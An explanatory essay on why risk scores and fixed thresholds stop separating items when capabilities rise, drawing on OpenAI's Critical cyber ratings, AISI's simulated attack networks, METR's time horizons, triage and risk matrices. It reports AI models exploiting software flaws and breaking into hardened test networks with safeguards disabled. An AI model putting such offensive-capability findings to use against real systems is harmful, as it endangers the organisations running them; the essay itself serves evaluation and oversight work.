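# Risk Scores That Saturate When Capabilities Rise Across the Board

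## Risk scores, thresholds and triage

A risk score is a number or grade that expresses how dangerous an item is, such as an AI model or a software flaw. Organisations that face more dangers than they can deal with at once usually set a threshold, a fixed score above which an item triggers some action. This works while some items score above the threshold and others below it. A capability shift, meaning a general rise in what AI systems can do, can push most items over the threshold within a few months, after which the score no longer helps anyone decide what to deal with first.

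OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in the autumn of 2026 are a small example of a risk score saturating. The company's published Preparedness Framework has a top grade of Critical, which OpenAI first gave to a model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). That model was GPT-6 Astra, released two days later. In early November OpenAI gave the same grade to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the pair, which rates both Critical and calls them the most capable models the company has released for cybersecurity tasks. Four models shared the top grade within eleven weeks. The grade still obliged OpenAI to tighten its safeguards, but an outside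 tester who knew only the grade could not have said which of the four most needed testing.

### Scores, tiers and triage

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of thresholds that other industries state in those terms. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, which leaves a third range in between. A tier is a named range with its own required response, such as OpenAI's High or Critical.

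Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe nearly as precisely as the aviation figure, so AI developers and regulators measure other things instead. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's published policy, known as a frontier safety framework, requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would prefer thresholds on risk itself in principle, but they judge risk estimates too unreliable and advise companies to base most decisions on capability for now. A capability grade describes what a model could do with the right tools and access, so it rises as models improve even where safeguards hold the actual risk steady. This is why OpenAI's judgments that Astra was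 Critical and that it was safe enough to release are consistent.

Triage means deciding which items to handle first when not all can be handled. The word comes from military medicine, and its medical definition is stricter than the everyday one. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* cites three conditions from the emergency-medicine literature: resources are at least moderately short, a professional assesses each patient, and an officer sets priorities using a system or criteria. Under the START method, which many American ambulance crews use at mass-casualty incidents, a responder spends up to a minute on each victim and assigns one of four colours, from green for the walking wounded to black for those beyond help.

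Coarse tiers like these group people without ranking them within each group. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* points out that under START and similar methods, patients in the same category can have very different chances of survival. It also argues that treating the worst injured first gives poor results when resources are scarce, because the same effort may save more people with less serious injuries. Even an accurate severity score is therefore only one of the inputs needed to set priorities. A score's discrimination is how well it separates more dangerous items from less dangerous ones, and a score that puts nearly everything in one tier has almost none.

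### Why organisations fix the cut-off in advance

One reason to use a fixed threshold despite these defects is that it is faster than case-by-case judgement. A responder with thirty casualties has no time to diagnose each one, and a regulator cannot study every AI model in depth. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but still recommend it as a first filter, since anyone can measure it early and cheaply.

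A fixed threshold also leads different people to make the same decision. According to *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, the organisers of San Diego County's triage teams believed that hospitals could share scarce care fairly only if they all followed the same process. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that AI thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model.

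Thresholds also make companies more accountable, because outsiders can check whether a company did what its own policy required at a given level. They cannot check this if the policy is to use good judgement. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, sixteen companies committed to setting out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

In AI, the most important reason to set a threshold is that it commits the developer in advance. A company that waits until it has a finished model to sell before deciding what counts as too dangerous has a strong motive to decide that this model is fine. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and list preventing it among the main benefits of a predefined limit. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) builds its proposal on "tripwire" capabilities. If a model gains a particular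 dangerous ability, its developer must have particular protections in place, but models without that ability don't require the expense. Painter, who directs policy at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly describes company policies as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025).

Fixed thresholds also have drawbacks. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company that must act when an estimate passes a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. Any threshold will also misclassify some items. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* distinguishes undertriage, where a patient gets less urgent care than the condition needs, from overtriage, where scarce care goes to someone who needs it less. Lowering a threshold reduces undertriage but increases overtriage. Too much overtriage wastes effort and can lead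 to alarm fatigue, where people respond less to alarms as the alarms become frequent or uninformative.

### AI models and software flaws

For AI models, the items are the models themselves, including new versions and specialised variants. The score comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with tests in which experts directed the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, then used the evidence to assign a tier. The developer acts on the result, sometimes with help from outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Few models arrive, but each takes a lot of time and computing power to handle. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It now monitors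 all of the model's tool use by outside customers, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as significant. Testers' time is also limited. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building AISI's hardest simulated network, which the models then solved at the first attempt.

Software flaws arrive in far greater numbers. A CVE is a publicly catalogued flaw with its own identifier, and the best-known score for CVEs is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The software's maker writes the repair, but every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Security teams seldom have the staff to install every repair as it comes out, and each installation may break something else. A severe flaw may never attract an attacker, so teams also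 need to know how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and KEV, the US government's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, lists flaws that attackers have already used.

Better AI models affect this second case in two ways, by finding new flaws and by making old ones more dangerous. Bot Mutiny gives figures for GPT-6 Cyber that show both. The model found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity, and it showed that 30 known issues were worse than previously reported. It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote working attacks for 166 with the same research set-up.

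### Three different failures

People use the word "saturation" loosely for several problems with different causes. A model can reach a test's maximum score, as Astra did with 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks, so no later model can score higher. Most items can cross a threshold, as OpenAI's four Critical models did. Or more items can arrive than anyone can handle, as when an emergency department has too many patients for its staff and beds. Here, saturation means only the loss of separation between items, whether at the top of a test or above a threshold, and excludes the problem of too many arrivals, which is a shortage of capacity.

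Each can happen without the others. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, close to the maximum, on a set of simulated network attacks that the testing company Irregular ran, yet OpenAI rated the model High, not Critical. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI rebuilt the test from recently disclosed flaws because it worried that the model might have seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That left plenty of room for better models to score higher, but Astra was still over the Critical threshold. Four models in eleven weeks is a heavy load for testers but hardly an endless queue, whereas an emergency department can overflow with people who are barely ill. *Emergency department triage* lists inappropriate use of the service as a common cause of overcrowding.

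The two problems need different fixes. A harder test might show which of two models rated Critical is the more capable attacker, but it wouldn't help a security team with ten times more flaws than working hours. Extra staff would shorten that team's queue, but the team would still have to decide which flaws to fix first.

### High danger or an easy test

A score can be high because the item is dangerous or because the test was easy, and the number alone does not show which. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that public cyber benchmarks cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals". His company's AI agents had surpassed all of those benchmarks within four weeks.

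Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averages 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. The testers concluded that attackers could use it to put real systems at meaningful risk, but they saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong and up-to-date defences. OpenAI's experts, however, reported working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two groups may have used different standards for "hardened", which is a problem because the word appears in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Either way, the perfect scores on individual tasks could not have settled whether Astra can successfully attack hardened targets.

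Full marks on a difficult test are much better evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI built the network with strong security controls and did not plant any way in, so the result is substantial evidence of danger. But the two Astra models have the same success rate, which shows that a test can be saturated even when it is hard.

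Easy tests can show that a model is not dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies had implicitly relied on low scores to justify their releases, on the reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. Evidence that a model is below a capability threshold is called a rule-out. Failing the quiz rules out the danger because any model capable of the dangerous task would pass, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous, since plenty of harmless models might pass too. A rule-out also requires that the testers got the model's best work out of it, and performance varies a good deal with the prompts, tools and time they allow.

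Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer may no longer be able to rule out that it has crossed the threshold, even if the developer hasn't shown that it has. For example, after a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A policy that acts when a developer cannot rule out a capability will fill its top tier sooner than one that waits for positive proof, and some of the models in that tier may not belong there.

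To show that a model is dangerous, an evaluator has to consider what someone could do with it, beyond how skilled it is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators measure this as uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The resulting success rate depends on the baseline, since the same increase in odds would raise a 10% success rate to about 34% but a 1% rate to only about 4.5%. A written protocol must also still be carried out, and a laboratory trial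 with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI models from mid-2025 on completing a multistage task.

Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Uplift over a group with only internet access includes everything earlier models could already do. If the group can use last year's models, each release can show a small uplift while the total keeps growing.

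## Why a threshold stops telling items apart when every score rises

Better tests would not prevent saturation. Even if every score measured danger exactly, a general rise in scores would quickly make a fixed threshold useless for deciding what to deal with first.

### A thousand items and time for a hundred

Suppose 1,000 items have scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and staff have time to handle 100 of them. The staff set the threshold at 1.28 because a tenth of the distribution lies above that value. They then handle all of the items above the threshold, which are the 100 or so most dangerous.

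If every score rises by 1.28, the threshold sits in the middle of the new distribution and about 500 items exceed it, but staff still have time for only 100. If they know only which items are flagged, they have to pick at random from the 500, so they can expect to handle about 20 of the worst 100. If the total rise is 2.56, about 900 items exceed the threshold and staff can expect to handle about 11 of the worst 100. At 3.61, about 990 items exceed it and the expected number is about 10, roughly the same as if staff had no scores and picked at random from all 1,000 items.

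If staff can handle C items and a larger number F are flagged, they can expect to reach C × C/F of the worst C. Without a score, they would reach C × C/N, where N is the total number of items. The flag therefore makes them N/F times as effective as choosing at random, which is ten times when it marks 10% of items, twice when it marks half, and 1.01 times when it marks 99%.

The threshold loses most of its usefulness early. A rise of only 0.44 standard deviations doubles the list to 200 items and halves the expected catch to 50, while going from 900 flagged items to 990 lowers it by only about one more. An organisation that waits until nearly everything is flagged before reconsidering its threshold has already lost most of the benefit.

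Whether the flagged share does harm depends on how many items an office can handle. An office with time for 500 could handle the whole list after the first rise and would miss none of the worst 100. An office with time for only 50 would have trouble even before the scores rose.

### Why entropy gives the wrong warning

Information theory has a standard measure of how much an observer learns from a signal, called entropy, and it seems a natural way to check whether a flag still works. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains it as average surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise value of −log<sub>2</sub> p, so a fair coin that lands heads yields one bit. Entropy is the average of these values, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. For a yes/no flag that marks a share p of items, it is:

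H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

The flag's entropy is 0.47 bits when it marks 10% of items and 1 bit when it marks half. By this measure, the first rise in scores roughly doubles the information in the flag, even though staff now miss 80 of the worst 100 items.

Entropy peaks at 50% because an even split is the hardest to predict. But staff with time for 100 items need to separate the top tenth from the rest, so an even split is no use to them. When the flag marks 90% of items, its entropy is back to 0.47 bits, the same as at 10%, because it again separates a tenth of the items from the others. That tenth is now the safest 100, which would help someone looking for items to ignore. Benish notes that information measures depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on what the outcomes mean, so the death of a patient who had an even chance of survival carries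 one bit, the same as a fair coin toss.

Mutual information, a related quantity, is a better guide. It measures how much one observation reduces uncertainty about something else, here whether an item is among the worst 100. That uncertainty starts at 0.47 bits per item, and the original flag removes all of it.

| Rise in every score | Items flagged | Worst 100 reached | Entropy of the flag (bits) | Information about the worst 100 (bits) |
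|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1.28 | 500 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 2.56 | 900 | 11 | 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 3.61 | 990 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.0015 |

The last column falls at every step because it depends on how many items staff can handle. For an office with time to handle 500, the equivalent column would peak after the first rise.

### The order survives an equal rise

An equal rise changes no item's rank. If one flaw scored 0.3 more than another beforehand, it still does afterwards. Staff who had kept the scores could sort the list, take the top 100, and reach all of the worst 100 after any of the three rises. The information disappears when someone reduces a score of 1.5 and a score of 4.5 to the same "yes". (Unequal rises can change the order itself, which is a separate problem.)

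Medical statisticians have long complained about sorting continuous measurements into categories. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, notes that doctors need categories to make decisions but statistical analysis doesn't. Categorizing discards information, and using only two categories discards the most.

When the score is an imperfect measure, even a well-placed cutoff discards information. Benish gives the example of a test where the results of healthy and sick people form two bell curves, one standard deviation apart, and one person in five is sick. The best possible cutoff provides 0.071 bits of information about who is sick, while the full result provides 0.106, so the cutoff loses about a third of the information. A result far above the cutoff is stronger evidence of disease than one just above it, but a doctor who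 sees only "positive" cannot tell the two apart. The original flag in the thousand-item example avoids this loss because its scores are exact and its threshold matches the staff's capacity.

Keeping the full score helps only if it is accurate enough to rank by. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores hazardous waste sites from 0 to 100 for its Superfund clean-up programme, and those scoring 28.50 or more qualify for a national priority list. According to the National Academies' *EPA's Priority Setting*, the agency chose that cutoff in 1982 so that at least 400 of the roughly 700 sites it had scored would make the list, as the law required. More than half of the scored sites therefore met the threshold from the start.

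EPA had the underlying scores but doesn't work through the sites in score order. EPA's *CERCLA, the NCP, HRS and the NPL* explains that the early inspections behind a score do not establish how far the contamination extends or what the right response is. The highest-scoring sites also don't always come to the agency's attention first, so following strict rank order would sometimes mean stopping work already under way. EPA relies on more detailed studies instead. The scores still seem to have some influence. Regional offices use them as a starting point when scheduling those studies, and 1990 research cited by the National Academies found a positive correlation between a site's score and the pace of later action.

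### When the scale has a maximum

Sorting by score also requires a scale that goes high enough. Suppose the scale in the thousand-item example stops at 3, so any item that would score higher gets a 3. Before the scores rise, this cap affects about one item. After the first rise, about 43 items tie at 3. Staff who sort by score take those 43 and the next 57, and still reach all of the worst 100.

After a rise of 2.56, about 330 items tie at 3. Staff have to pick 100 of them at random and can expect to reach 30 of the worst 100. After a rise of 3.61, about 729 items tie, and the expected number falls to 14. Ties are harmless until the tied group exceeds capacity, after which sorting fails in the same way as the flag did. No threshold can separate identical scores, so someone has to measure the items again on a longer scale. A test likewise cannot rank AI models that all get full marks.

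The Superfund score includes a cap of this kind. It multiplies ratings for the likelihood that a site releases contamination, the nature of the waste, and the people or ecosystems exposed. Every site where monitoring confirms a release into groundwater, for example, gets the maximum likelihood rating for groundwater, so only the other two ratings can separate those sites.

A capped scale can stop distinguishing the best products when technology improves generally, as happened with European energy labels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recounts how the original grades, from A (best) to G (worst), became insufficient as new appliances used less power. Regulators added A+, then A++ and A+++, and eventually reset the scale to A to G. Krisper argues that a label stating power consumption in watts would have avoided this problem. Watts have no top grade,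 so a more efficient fridge always gets a different number.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a score that is coarse from the start. It is a table of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a colour, usually from green for low risk to red for high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression.

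Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) defines risk as probability multiplied by impact, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. Without further information, ranking two hazards of the same colour in the matrix is no better than guessing at random.

A matrix can also rank hazards of different colours in the wrong order. A probability of 0.8 with an impact of 0.3 gives the same risk as 0.3 with 0.8, and combinations with equal risk form a downward-sloping curve on the matrix. The cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow this curve. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve of equal risk would cross that edge, and some points in the green cell would have a higher risk than some points in the red cell. A matrix that reliably separates its highest risks from its lowest must therefore have at least one colour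 in between.

Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and impact not move a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as the red and green cells allow. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all the requirements. In that colouring, the top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow.

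Even this matrix reliably ranks few pairs of hazards. If hazards are spread evenly across it, 43% of random pairs share a colour. Only 12% pair a red hazard with a green one, the one combination of colours that guarantees the right order. But counting separated pairs can mislead in the same way as entropy. In the thousand-item example, the flag separates 18% of pairs at first and 50% after the first rise, even though it has become much worse at finding the worst 100.

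Suppose that better AI tools then made every hazard more likely, until all of them sat in the top row of the matrix. Each hazard's colour would depend on impact alone. Krisper gives the general rule that a factor with the same rating for every risk is irrelevant to the ranking. The matrix would still separate severe hazards from mild ones, so it would be more useful than a single yes/no flag, but it would no longer show which of two equally severe hazards was more likely.

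Cox shows that a risk matrix can be worse than random when severe hazards are rare and frequent hazards are mild. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a frequency of 0.40 gets the lowest grade because it is low on both scales, and its risk is 0.14. One with a severity of 0.10 and a frequency of 0.65 gets a medium grade because it is frequent, but its risk is only 0.065. Every hazard graded medium in this example is less risky than every hazard graded low.

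Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's claims on infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of pattern in which Cox warned that a matrix could do worse than random. Range compression was clear, since the low grade covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But among the observed infections, those with the higher grade carried the higher risk. The researchers found reversals only after they added four hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. One dataset can't settle how often reversals occur in practice, but range compression, the part of Cox's critique that bears on saturation, doesn't depend on an unusual pattern in the data.

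In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) reproduces a US Army matrix whose three red cells also contain the numbers 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4, and takes such numbers as a sign that users need more detail than the colours provide. The numbers add less detail than they appear to, because two hazards in the same cell still get the same number. Analysts also calculate them from the ranks of the categories, such as 1 for "almost never" and 5 for "almost certain". Krisper objects that such ranks only support ordering, so adding or multiplying them has no mathematical basis.

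### When capacity is the real fault

This argument assumes that the organisation can handle only 100 items, and a critic could reply that this capacity needs to increase. If all 500 flagged items truly need action, the threshold is right and the organisation needs five times as many staff. Raising the threshold to 2.56 would cut the list back to 100, but it would treat 400 dangerous items as acceptable. Similarly, if every British nuclear plant exceeded the regulators' limit on the risk of death to the public, nobody would conclude that the limit had stopped working.

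This is a good argument for thresholds that mark a level of danger nobody should accept, as the nuclear limit does and as AI developers intend their capability thresholds to do. It is much weaker for a cutoff like Superfund's 28.50. The National Academies found that this number had no apparent significance as an absolute level of risk, so a score of 30 cannot by itself show that a site needs cleaning up.

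Even where the threshold is right, somebody has to choose which items to handle first until more staff arrive. How much worse it is to choose at random than to take the worst items first depends on how harm increases above the threshold. If all flagged items are equally harmful, random choice is no worse, and staff need only the flag. If harm is proportional to how far a score exceeds the threshold, then after the first rise a random 100 flagged items would account for about 45% as much harm as the worst 100. After the largest rise the figure is 58%, because flagged items are typically so far above the threshold that the differences between them matter less. If the worst 100 cause all the harm, the figure is 20% after the first rise and 10% after the largest.

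Adding staff also helps less than sorting the list by score. After the first rise, staff who could see only which items were flagged would reach an expected 20 of the worst 100, and doubling their capacity to 200 items would raise that to 40. The original staff could reach all 100 by sorting the list, provided the scores were accurate and had not hit a maximum.

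## Tests that models almost fully solve

The thousand items in the earlier example had exact scores, but an AI model's test score is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks. The estimate becomes less precise well before the score reaches its maximum, so two models that score 97% and 99% may be about equally capable or differ greatly in capability.

### Why easy tasks reveal little

Exam designers use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In a simple version, the probability p that a model solves a task is:

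p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time on a task one unit below its ability and 95% of the time on a task three units below.

One attempt at a task provides a²p(1 − p) of what statisticians call information about ability. (This quantity measures precision and is different from the entropy of a flag.) It is greatest at 50% success and falls towards zero as success becomes certain. Information from separate tasks adds up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is one divided by the square root of the total. For 100 equally difficult tasks with a = 1 and one attempt at each, the results are:

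| Success rate | Total information | Standard error of ability | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.46 | about 530 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.0 | about 2,500 |

The score also changes little near the top. One more unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 99% only to 99.6%, which is less than one additional success on 100 tasks.

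If a model solves all 100 tasks, the method can't give a best estimate of its ability, because the higher the assumed ability, the better it fits the result. A model three units above the tasks' difficulty would get a perfect score less than 1% of the time, one five units above would get it about half the time, and one ten units above would almost always get it. A tester can say with 95% confidence that the model is at least 3.5 units above the difficulty, but can't set an upper limit, whether 10 units or 50, because that would require some failures.

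Tests that mix easy and hard tasks remain more useful as models improve. Ten tasks that a model solves half the time provide as much information as about 250 tasks that it solves 99% of the time, so a few hard tasks can provide most of a test's information. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on individual network-attack tasks, Sol scored 94%, which left Astra almost no room to do better. But on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, called Elite, and those failures put an upper limit on the models' estimated ability, which the easier tests can't do.

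FrontierCyber also shows how hard it is to build a task of a chosen difficulty. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Astra solved 39% of those labelled Hard and only 30% of those labelled Medium. Sol's rates were 14% for Easy, 15% for Medium and 17% for Hard, so the labels were almost useless for predicting which challenges Sol would solve.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

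To set a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of the task's length t as difficulty, the logarithm of the horizon h as ability, and β as the steepness. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. To estimate the margin of error, it repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data, refits the curve each time and records how much h varies.

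The margin of error depends heavily on the number of long tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

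Even the larger collection soon had too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the February result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends further above the central estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3), as expected when a model fails few tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours was more than twice the length of any task METR had tested.

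On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### When the choice of curve changes the answer

Where a test has few tasks, the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and analysts can reasonably choose different shapes. METR examined this using Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the end of its task range. METR had already found a mistake in its calculation, a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

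When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Opus 4.6's original horizon therefore partly reflected how often it failed tasks of a few minutes. Its unaltered curve fell to 80% success at about 70 minutes but did not reach 50% until 12 hours. A slope that shallow implies that the model would still solve about 37% of 30-hour tasks.

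Other reasonable curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that correcting for errors in the human times would lower the figure by 25–40%. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised models' horizons by 28–47%. However, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR's data are therefore more reliable for measuring how fast AI is improving than for determining whether a particular model has passed a fixed limit of, say, 16 hours.

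The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve, replacing METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one. It cannot show whether difficulty levels off again beyond the longest tasks, and they recommend checking as test-makers add longer ones.

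METR has since added longer tasks. Its latest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks have restored some room at the top of the scale, but METR still relies on estimated human times there, where the scale matters most.

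### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Models solved three of these ranges for the first time in 2026.

| Range | First solve reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
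| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives partial results as well as full solves. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. If AISI had counted only full solves, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, along with much weaker models. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) per run. Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so even its failed runs did not show the most it could do.

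Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The improvement on The Last Ones, from three solves to six, could therefore be luck, though a first solve of Cooling Tower is harder to explain that way.

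AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Zero Energy was its hardest replacement for them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so AISI can be 95% confident that its true success rate there is above about 78%, assuming that the runs were independent. If the true rate is r, the chance of 12 successes in a row is r<sup>12</sup>, which equals 5% when r is about 0.78. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the limit is 76%, excluding the runs that did not finish.

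Neither limit shows how a model would perform on a harder network. In the logistic model with a = 1, the 12 successes are compatible with an ability 1.3 units above Zero Energy's difficulty or six units above it. On a network three units harder, a model with the lower ability would succeed about 15% of the time, and one with the higher ability about 95%. A security team whose network is better defended than Zero Energy would want to know which figure is closer, but more runs on Zero Energy would reveal this very slowly.

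Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
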